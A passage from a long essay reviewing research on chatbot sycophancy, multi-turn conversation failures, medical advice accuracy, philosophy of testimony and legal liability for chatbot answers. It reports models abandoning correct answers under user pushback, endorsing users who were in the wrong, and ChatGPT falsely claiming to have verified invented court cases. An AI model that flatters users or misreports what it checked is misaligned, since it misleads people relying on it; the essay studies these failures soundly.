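Seven of the eight models accepted an argument more often when a user made it than when they judged the same argument next to their own. GPT-4o mini accepted arguments more often as a judge. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80% of its correct answers in conversation and 43% as a judge. All the models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so the objections did some good.

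The last row of the table matters most to an ordinary user, because people do write like that. At those rates, if half of a user's objections are right, only about 55% of the objections the chatbot accepts are right, so its "you're right" is almost no evidence that the user is right. If the model were acting as a judge, it would side with a correct argument about 64% of the time.

Kim and Khashabi attribute the success of the short replies to their casual, assertive style. But their formal replies also told the model to consider its earlier analysis before choosing, and the casual ones didn't. That reminder to weigh both sides may explain some of the difference they attribute to tone. Either way, they are right that a user who wants to know which of two answers is better should open a new conversation and ask for a comparison without saying whose answer is whose. They tested models from 2025,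 and the "users" were templates filled with other models' answers.

### Agreement about personal conflicts

A user who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister can't look up the answer afterwards, as they could for a question about medicine or logic. They often want an outside opinion precisely because they can't trust their own. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One set of questions was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models on average told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

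The Decoder gives an example from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer explained that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

In the most realistic of the experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the other half. Compared with the second group, people who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined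 to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in an earlier experiment, in which 804 people only read about a dispute and an AI's verdict.

The size of these effects calls for caution because the experiment compared an agreeing chatbot with one instructed to disapprove. A balanced chatbot would presumably fall somewhere in between, and some of the difference may come from people softening under criticism. The agreeing version was realistic, though, because it endorsed users' actions about as often as the commercial models did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

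Participants in the preprint's experiments described the agreeing chatbot as objective and fair about as often as they did the disagreeing one. People usually notice when a friend agrees with everything, because other friends know the story too, but the participants had no second opinion to compare with the chatbot's. The agreeing chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view.

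### Facts that arrive one at a time

In most conversations, the user never objects. They start with a vague request and add details as they come up, as people do with each other. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models handle this. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, arithmetic, summarising and similar tasks, and cut each one into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

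In one of the problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he needs five hours. A model that receives the detail about melting last may already have answered three hours, and then has to discard that answer. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived whole. Listing all the pieces in one message lowered performance by only about 5%, so splitting up the instruction explains little of the drop.

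The models' ability fell only modestly, with their best attempts at a given problem 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi trace this to the models answering too early. The models filled in missing details with guesses, proposed a full solution, and kept building on it after the guesses had turned out wrong. Two turns were enough to produce the effect. Repeating all the facts in a final message partly helped. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, compared with 93 when the model had everything from the start. A user whose conversation has gone wrong will therefore often do better to start again with everything in one message than to keep correcting the chatbot.

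Researchers disagree about whether the models are entirely to blame. The 2026 paper *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* points out that the simulated users were passive and never corrected a model's wrong assumption. It attributes the failures to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and reports that rewriting the user's messages before the model gets them recovers much of the loss. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than their simulated ones, because their simulated users eventually supplied every necessary fact. Both points seem right, since real users may correct a wrong assumption, such as the one about the snowballs, but may also leave out a necessary fact, as a patient might with the blood thinner.

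Newer models still have the problem, though to very different degrees. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used patients' real questions and follow-up questions, with answers scored from 0 to 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. Part of the drop may be because follow-up questions are harder. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tested 22 model configurations on 209 long conversations in Chinese. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 scored highest, but strict accuracy remained low. The models tended to favour whatever the user had mentioned last, and often went ahead with a task before a condition set by the user had been met. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that systems which retrieve documents, as chatbots with web search do, also lose accuracy when a question is spread over several turns, sometimes after they have found the right evidence.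 However, at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance, so the weakness isn't inherent in the technology.

### Patients who don't know what to mention

The Oxford trial shows how much can depend on the questions a chatbot doesn't ask. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that diagnostic accuracy was only 34.5% when laypeople described the cases to the models, compared with about 94% when the models worked alone, largely because the users gave incomplete or distorted information. The trial dates from 2025, so its models are well behind those of late 2026. Its participants were also acting out cases they had read about, and people with real stomach pain may describe it better.

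Users' own accounts fit this explanation. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, a small 2026 study, researchers watched 15 people use chatbots for health questions. Eight said the empty input box left them unsure how to begin and what to disclose. One wondered whether to start with a few symptoms or an entire medical history. Another planned to write something and wait for the chatbot's questions, an approach that works well with a doctor.

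Complete information doesn't guarantee good advice either. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, read written cases and judged how urgently each person needed care, which is a separate skill from naming the disease. It underestimated the urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home.

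### Training chatbots to ask and to disagree

One could reply that companies can fix these problems, and there is good evidence that they can improve how chatbots ask questions. Breda and colleagues, mostly at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a symptom checker built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four were instructed to interview the user before or while suggesting diagnoses, using either the standard questions that medical students learn or questions the model chose. The researchers counted a result as accurate if the model's top five diagnoses included the one that the participant later reported receiving from a clinician.

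The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead, and each of the four beat it separately. Standard questions did not beat the model's own by more than chance could explain. Every group used the same model, which was already old when the study appeared, so the gain came from the instructions alone. The accuracy figures rest on the minority of participants who reported a diagnosis, and clinicians examined 517 of those cases. Clinicians who read the same transcripts proposed less accurate lists than the model did, but they couldn't question the patients themselves, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

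A chatbot's clarifying questions can mislead users, because in a conversation between people a sensible question is a sign that the other person is following. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or having a smart lock installed. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions from the chatbot. The researchers planted a mistake in two of the three recommendations each person received. In the lock scenario, for example, the chatbot might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves and respect the answer, but recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user had said one week.

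People who had answered the chatbot's questions felt better understood and spent less time on the recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group, which is reasonable because the recommendations matched their preferences better. But they also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the mistake was in the part of the decision the chatbot had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. A pharmacist's questions may well make customers less careful in the same way, but Zheng and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison.

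Training a model to disagree is harder than training it to ask questions, because a model that always keeps its answers will keep the wrong ones too. In Kim and Khashabi's table, the formal reply with no reasoning rarely got models to change an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Yao and colleagues say a model should keep an answer it is confident in when the user offers neither a reason nor an alternative, give more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and yield more easily when it is unsure. None of their 13 versions did all three, but each behaviour appeared in at least one. For instance, the released version of Qwen 2.5 yielded to "I think the answer is B" on almost all the answers it was least sure of, but on only about a quarter of those it was most sure of. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that would stop preference training from increasing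 sycophancy while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

Recent commercial models have improved unevenly. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had 16 models continue real conversations and used another model to check each reply for undesirable habits, including a flattering tone. Grok 4.7 did best, failing 20.1% of the checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 flattered far more in long conversations than in their first replies, which a test of first replies alone would not have shown. The gap was smaller in the later Opus 5.5.

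Companies also have to want the change, and their customers' preferences discourage it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants given a choice between a sycophantic chatbot and more balanced ones chose the sycophantic one. They found the conversation easier and felt understood, but didn't think the advice was better. Public embarrassment can outweigh such preferences for a while. In 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of ChatGPT after complaints that it had become too flattering.

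## Who is responsible for what a chatbot says

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT after many users complained. A single user who gets a wrong answer is in a weaker position, because a chatbot, unlike a pharmacist, faces no consequences for the mistake. How much this matters depends on what justifies people in believing what others tell them, which philosophers dispute, and on what the law does for someone harmed by a wrong answer.

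### Two accounts of believing what we are told

One account, testimonial reliabilism, is based on how often a source is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who says a concert starts in an hour. The listener may believe it because the friend is nearly always right about concerts and the listener is good at telling when the friend isn't being honest. Reliabilists disagree about whether the speaker, the listener, or both must be reliable.

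According to the assurance account in Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), someone who tells you something openly takes responsibility for its truth, and this gives you a reason to believe it. Moran thinks this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. A fingerprint shows that someone was in a shop even if they left it by accident, whereas an assurance has to be given deliberately.

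*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. If a woman tells a man that it is noon, she has no reason to mind if he doubts her watch, but if he doubts her, he slights her by turning the invitation down. A passer-by who overhears and ignores her doesn't slight her, because she wasn't talking to them. The speaker takes on a burden in return. If someone challenges the man about the time, he may demand a reason from her, and if she has none, she has misled him. Hinchman thinks her word gives the man a reason to believe that it is noon, but one that other facts can defeat, such as his having seen her bang the watch against a lamp-post.

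The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raised the best-known objection to the assurance account. In her example, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn eavesdrops. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend assured only you, but it is hard to see why that would make your belief any better founded than hers.

Lackey seems right that the assurance doesn't make the shop any more likely to be open. But if the shop is shut, you can complain to your friend and Evelyn can't. According to the encyclopedia's notes to the entry, Moran and Benjamin McMyler use this right of complaint to argue for the assurance account, and Lackey is among those who have replied. Even if their argument fails, you have this right and Evelyn doesn't. A chatbot user may be in Evelyn's position, with a good reason to believe the answer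 but nobody to complain to if it is wrong.

### A colleague and a chatbot that are each right 95% of the time

Suppose a new pharmacy assistant needs to find out which of 100 cold remedies contain paracetamol. The assistant can ask an experienced colleague or a chatbot, and either would get 95 right.

On the reliability account, the two sources look equally good, so anyone who would take the colleague's word should also take the chatbot's. If the chatbot improved to 97%, it would be the better source. This is a strong argument for chatbots, and people who dislike them should accept it where it applies.

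Even if the colleague and the chatbot make the same number of mistakes, though, they can differ in ways that matter to a reliabilist. Suppose the colleague hesitates over ten of the remedies, and four of the five mistakes are among those ten. The assistant can catch four mistakes by checking just those ten answers. If the chatbot sounds equally sure about everything, checking ten answers at random catches half a mistake on average. These figures are invented, but the models that Kousar and colleagues tested on painkiller questions sounded nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A mistake that the chatbot makes consistently also affects every pharmacy that uses it, while the colleague's mistakes mostly affect one shop.

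On the assurance account, the colleague and the chatbot differ even if their mistakes follow the same pattern. When the colleague gives a wrong answer, the assistant can ask how it happened and may learn that the colleague was thinking of the old packaging. The colleague owes the assistant a correction and will probably be more careful next time. If the manager asks why a customer got bad advice, the assistant can say who gave the information. Nobody has given the assistant their word that the chatbot's answer is right, so an assistant who repeats it to a customer is the first person to vouch for it.

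A reliabilist could reply that blame matters only because it makes people careful, and that the 95% already includes the effect of that care. This is correct about the chance that a particular answer is true, but it leaves out what happens after the five wrong answers. The error rate is nearly all that matters when little depends on the answer, but when a wrong answer could put someone in hospital, it also matters whether anyone has to explain the mistake, put it right and pay for the damage.

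### Whether anyone can state a chatbot's reliability

Users don't know how often their chatbot is right, and Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that anyone could give them a figure such as 95%. A figure for ChatGPT implies nothing about Gemini's accuracy. Developers also keep changing each system, and when a well-known mistake disappears, they may have improved the system generally or only fixed that one answer. Accuracy also depends on the topic and on small differences in how the user words the question.

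These are good reasons not to quote one figure for chatbots in general. They apply less to a figure for one version of one model on one kind of question, such as the painkiller results from Kousar and colleagues. But the user's question may not resemble those in the test, and the company may have replaced the model since.

A colleague's accuracy varies by topic too, but people usually find out where a colleague's knowledge ends. Magnus explains that using the right vocabulary is a modest sign of knowledge, because someone who has learned to talk like a physicist has usually picked up some physics. Neither chatbot users nor readers of AI-written articles can rely on this sign.

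The encyclopedia describes a problem for reliabilism. Rebecca, who is reliable, tells you that traffic is bad on one road, and Umar, who isn't, tells you that another is clear. Some versions of reliabilism imply that you may believe Rebecca but not Umar, which seems odd when you can't tell which of them is reliable. Even if a very accurate chatbot exists, a user who can't tell it from a poor one has a similar problem. Published tests help. Users can also keep track of their own questions, which helps if they find out which answers were wrong.

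Magnus also makes the stronger claim that a chatbot can't be an authority at all. He thinks it models only what people write and has no independent connection to the things they write about, so its sentences are "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, produced without concern for whether they are true. Magnus considers an experiment in which a model trained only on records of the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a general chatbot's training mixes such games with everything else people have written, including Shakespeare's *Othello*, so some conversations will inevitably cause it to make mistakes. This doesn't show how many mistakes to expect, and a source that occasionally makes them can still be accurate enough to rely on, as many human experts are.

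### What kind of source a chatbot is

Most theories of testimony exclude machines. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that passengers can have good grounds for believing them. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that this exclusion rests on three assumptions about testifiers. The theories assume that a testifier must intend to testify, that others must be able to judge the testifier as a rational and responsible agent, and that listeners must be able to trust the testifier in a way that leaves room for betrayal, whereas a machine can only disappoint them.

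Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher, treats beliefs we get from computers as based on an instrument, like a temperature read off a thermometer. Freiman quotes his remark that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, "but not the computer itself". This is sensible for a calculator but harder to apply to a chatbot, because no programmer wrote the answer, and the chatbot's maker can't state a margin of error for each answer as a thermometer's maker can for each reading. Freiman adds that theories of instruments deal with signs and indicators, while a chatbot produces sentences that people can believe or reject.

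Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, keeps the usual theories of meaning and reinterprets what users are doing. On several of those theories, chatbot output is literally meaningless, because nobody intends anything by it. Yet someone who asks the voice assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory proposes that users play a game of make-believe in which the text is a prop and a fictional character has answered them. People can learn about the real world from such games, such as when they are told that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. Mallory calls what chatbots provide "quasi-testimony".

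Mallory applies this to a famous story about ELIZA, a simple chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign that people are easily deluded. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at a character's death in the theatre, and that she simply wanted privacy while typing about personal matters.

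Make-believe is a good description of many people's relationships with companion chatbots. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) cites a woman who customised ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend and said she didn't believe he was real, though his effects on her life were. The description is less convincing for someone who asks a chatbot about paracetamol and then swallows the tablet. Mallory would reply that people also act on the results of a pocket calculator, and he counts using one as make-believe. But if make-believe covers calculators, we learn little about chatbots in particular by applying the term to them. Mallory's theory is also unnecessary if Stone and Stojnić are right that ordinary conventions give chatbot sentences their meaning. And he leaves open whether users should believe an answer, which he says depends on how the particular system works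 and what data it uses.

Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state something, a machine must generate and deliver it without another person's direct involvement, and it must seem to the listener like something a human would say. A navigation system that announces a road closure would qualify. Because the last condition depends on the listener's impression, the same closure shown as a red line on a map would presumably not count, though the driver learns the same thing. Weng Hong accepts in *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026) that AI can testify, but argues that a halfway concept of quasi-testimony is unnecessary.

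Goldberg and Freiman disagree about what to call a chatbot's output, but both hold people responsible for it. Freiman writes that many people share responsibility for what an AI system says, and that the organisations behind it should answer for it. Renaming the output doesn't help a user work out which of those people to approach.

### Respect, truth and sincerity

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present language models can't even make assertions. By an assertion he means speech that can pass on knowledge in the way people do when they give their word. He grants that models might have something that works like a belief or an intention, and argues from respect instead:

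1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for the other person.
2. Present language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. Making assertions requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertions do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present language models can't make assertions.

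Discursive respect is a disposition to take proper account of what the other person wants from the conversation and to speak accordingly. A pharmacist shows it when they realise that a customer wants to know whether a second tablet is safe and make sure to get the answer right.

In the second step, Almotahari argues that respect within a joint project must go both ways, because someone who benefits from another person's respect without returning it is "mooching". If a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would therefore owe it respect in return. He maintains that users owe chatbots no respect, and concludes that chatbots have no discursive respect for users.

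Someone who thinks that language models may already deserve some moral consideration could reject this step, because they won't grant that users owe models nothing. Another critic may agree that users owe models nothing, because models have no feelings, but see no reason why a system without feelings couldn't take proper account of a user's goal. Almotahari anticipates this second objection. He says that a state that created no debt wouldn't be similar enough to respect to play the same role in conversation. That may be true of respect, but a customer who wants the right dose may be satisfied with a system that reliably takes the goal into account. Almotahari doesn't deny that people can learn from such a system, and suggests that language models might inform people the way reliable clocks do.

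Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a related conclusion using the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In Habermas's theory, a person who speaks to reach an understanding claims that the statement is true, that it is appropriate to say, and that they mean it. The listener can challenge each claim. Monti argues that a chatbot can't properly make or defend any of them, because it has no experience of the world, no place among people who have obligations to one another, and no inner life to express. He thinks that showing the training sources behind a chatbot's answer would reduce this problem but not solve it.

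Monti's argument is weakest when applied to truth, because a user can check a dosing limit against the packet whether a person or a chatbot states it. It is much stronger when applied to sincerity, as when ChatGPT assured Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading her essays. A person who says something like that can be lying, but others can later hold them responsible for the lie.

Even if a chatbot can't vouch for anything, the company that runs it might vouch for what it says. Freiman and the philosopher Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee reads it out but not when a computer does. Either way, passengers can reasonably expect the airport to stand by it. Organisations can also vouch for statements that none of their members believed. The encyclopedia's example is a 2002 report by the UN's Population Commission, whose members divided the research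 among themselves. None of them knew the combined findings until the report came out, but the Commission still seems to have testified to those findings.

An airline or a software company could adopt its chatbot's answers in the same way. But the Commission released one report, which anyone could examine, while a company hasn't seen the answers its chatbot gives and often warns that they may be wrong. Companies tend to say they haven't vouched for such answers, and courts have begun to decide whether that is enough to avoid responsibility for them.

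### Who has to pay and who has to explain

Accountability has two parts, and someone can have one without the other. A person is answerable for a statement if they have to justify it or take it back when others challenge it. A person or company is liable if it has to pay for the harm the statement causes. A pharmacist is usually both, but an insurer may pay for the pharmacist's mistake without knowing anything about the drug involved.

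When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he booked a flight with Air Canada. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), employees later told him this wasn't allowed. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. It still refused the refund, pointing out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the right information.

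Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and said that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

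The ruling made the airline liable although no employee had made the statement or could explain why they had thought it was true. It also put the cost on the party that could fix the chatbot, which a user can't do by correcting it in conversation. The chatbot dates from the month ChatGPT came out, so it was presumably an older kind of program. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on how the program produces its text, so it would apply equally to a language model on a company's website.

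A Georgia court decided the other way in May 2025, when it ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. In 2023, a journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights organisation, and ChatGPT wrongly said that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the organisation's money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that this was invented. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes Walters's suit as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had defamed someone.

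*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a blog post by the law professor Eric Goldman, sets out the court's three grounds for rejecting Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up, wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, because knowingly releasing a system that will make some mistakes isn't negligence in itself. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it settles little, but he notes that if warnings are enough to defeat such claims, nobody will be able to bring them.

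Hinchman observes that people can avoid being held to account by saying something in a way that keeps the listener from taking it as telling. On the assurance account, a company does something similar with every answer at once when it publishes fluent, confident answers under a general notice that they may be wrong. Users can't tell from the notice which answers to doubt, and it helps only those who go on to check. It also does nothing for a person in Walters's position, because it is addressed to the user and not to the people the answer is about.

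The two rulings are compatible because the facts differed. Air Canada's customer lost money because he believed false information from its chatbot about the airline's own rules, whereas the journalist didn't believe ChatGPT's false information about somebody else. Neither case involved someone who was harmed by following a general-purpose chatbot's advice, such as advice about a medicine.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a companion chatbot after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long conversations with it. Two days after Walters lost, a federal judge in Florida let most of the mother's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in it. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how to distinguish the two.

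Voinea and colleagues discuss the same death and argue that such companies are morally responsible for harm they could broadly foresee. Readers reportedly killed themselves after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, but Goethe couldn't watch his readers or change their copies. A chatbot company can monitor conversations, restrict topics and alter the system after release. It also designs companions that blur fiction and reality. The argument from control also applies to ordinary mistakes. A company that can see its chatbot repeatedly approving double doses, and can change it, has little excuse for not doing so.

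The revised EU Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though a court may presume part of this in technically complex cases. They don't have to show that the company was careless. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms, so a notice like OpenAI's wouldn't be a complete defence, although warnings can affect how much safety the public is entitled to expect.

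The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or harm to a reputation, so neither Moffatt nor Walters could have used it. Someone who took an overdose on a chatbot's advice might be able to, if a wrong answer counts as a defect. That is uncertain because, according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice decided under the old rules that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. The Austrian paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who did so had a skin reaction. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong dose is also only information. The injured person could reply that generating answers is what the software does, so a wrong dose is more like a wrong reading from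 a blood sugar meter.

Even generous liability rules don't make a company better able to explain why its chatbot gave a particular answer. A company that pays damages for an overdose caused by such an answer may be able to say how it trained and tested the model, but it usually can't give the kind of reason a pharmacist could, such as having misread the label.

### Lawyers who vouch for invented cases

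Courts have readily found someone responsible when a lawyer uses a chatbot. Magnus recounts that in 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers who had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it could not access.

The lawyers were fined for their assurance, but OpenAI paid nothing for the chatbot's. Lawyers who sign a filing vouch for it, and a judge can make them produce each decision it cites or explain why they can't. They are in the same position as the pharmacy assistant who passes on a chatbot's answer to a customer. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. He had collected several hundred by the end of 2025, many of them about people who represented themselves.

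These cases are also a reason not to expect too much of accountability. The lawyers knew that a court could punish them for false citations, and they filed the citations anyway. The threat of sanctions makes people careful only if they suspect an error, and a fluent answer with case names and page numbers gives them little reason to suspect one. Accountability did provide a remedy, because the judge knew whom to question and fine.

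### Anonymous people

One could object that human text often has no accountable author either. A person who looks up paracetamol online may find a pseudonymous Reddit comment, and nobody can sue a stranger who gives wrong directions. Magnus recalls that *The New York Times* asked in 2006 whether readers could judge a Wikipedia article credible without knowing who wrote it. Many people now use Wikipedia every day without knowing who wrote the articles they read.

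The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006, an earlier version of the entry) describes several reasons to believe strangers: most of what people say is true, lying about the way to a petrol station gains nothing, and listeners reject what is plainly absurd. It also notes that reputation and sanctions have much less force in large communities where people can stay anonymous. But even an anonymous person has some knowledge of the matter and usually some wish not to mislead. A stranger who gives directions has often been to the petrol station, can see that the driver looks confused, and would be embarrassed to be caught inventing a road.

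Wikipedia makes up for its editors' anonymity with public scrutiny, which private chatbot answers lack. Editors can dispute a sentence openly, and the site records each change. If someone corrects a dosing limit, the next reader sees the corrected version and doesn't have to trust the editor, because other people can check the edit.

The objection holds for an anonymous comment that nobody has examined. Its writer may know nothing about medicines, will probably never hear that the advice was wrong, and faces no penalty if it was. A user choosing between that comment and a chatbot should go by which is more often right, and that may well be the chatbot. Human authorship is therefore a poor reason to prefer an answer. The advantage belongs to people and institutions that others can find, question and hold responsible for their answers, such as the pharmacist, the colleague in the next room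 or the lawyer who signed the filing.

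## Discussing a problem with a person compared with discussing it with a chatbot

Two people who argue about a problem often reach a better answer than either would alone, even if nobody will hold them accountable for it. A chatbot can also argue, so it might provide the same benefit. Researchers have looked for this benefit using exam questions, programming tasks and conspiracy theories.

### Why arguing helps

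A puzzle published by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1966 shows how much discussion can help. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back? The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4. Only about 10% of people working alone get it right, according to Sperber and Mercier's *Reasoning as a social competence*.

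In 1998, the psychologists Moshman and Geil gave the puzzle to some students individually and to others in groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, only about 43% of groups of six will contain such a person (1 − 0.91⁶), so many groups must have worked it out together. Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another.

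In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments meant to persuade. This would explain why people reason badly alone, when they mostly look for support for what they already think and settle for weak reasons. They are stricter with other people's arguments, so people in a discussion press each other for better reasons.

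*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) found that people often reject their own arguments when they think someone else made them. In the first experiment, 237 people solved five logic problems and wrote down a reason for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with an answer and a reason that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and reason as the other person's, and told the participant that they had originally given a different answer. Among those who didn't notice, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right answers, so they weren't simply dismissing whatever a stranger said. The exact figures are less certain because the researchers left out the 53% of participants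 who said they had noticed the switch. In a second experiment, 58% rejected their own argument.

People examine arguments closely mainly when they disagree with the conclusion, so Mercier argues in a 2016 review that discussion helps more when opinions conflict more. A chatbot that agrees too readily gives users new arguments for what they already believe, and they have little reason to check those arguments. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works, so users may not notice what they are missing.

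### Medical students in trios and with a chatbot

*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with multiple-choice medical questions. The participants, whether students or language models, answered alone, discussed the questions and answered again. The table gives the share of correct answers.

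| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Students in trios | 75.4% | 85.2% |
| Students without discussion | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Student–chatbot pairs, weaker partner | 52.6% | 81.5% |
| Student–chatbot pairs, stronger partner | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| Pairs of models, weaker partner | 71.9% | 78.0% |
| Pairs of models, stronger partner | 80.3% | 77.7% |
| Trio of models, best member | 82.5% | 78.5% |

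For the first two rows, 60 Israeli medical students answered 42 internal medicine questions with two options each. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss the questions in group chats of three, without having to agree, and the other half to answer again alone. The averages leave out seven students who did no better than guessing. Discussion also helped the best student in each trio, whose average score rose from 80.3% to 85.3%. A vote in each trio before the discussion would have scored only 78.6%, so the discussion did more than pool the students' first answers. Some of the gain may come from extra time, because the trios spent a median of 51 minutes on the second round, compared with 11 for the students working alone.

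The trios also used their members' confidence well. A student who disagreed with the other two and had rated their own confidence 5 out of 5 was right in 20 of 28 cases. In one conversation Sheffer and colleagues reproduce, the only student with the right answer was also the most confident and persuaded the other two, one of whom had said "I honestly have no idea." The researchers had asked the students to state how certain they were, which people don't always do in ordinary conversations.

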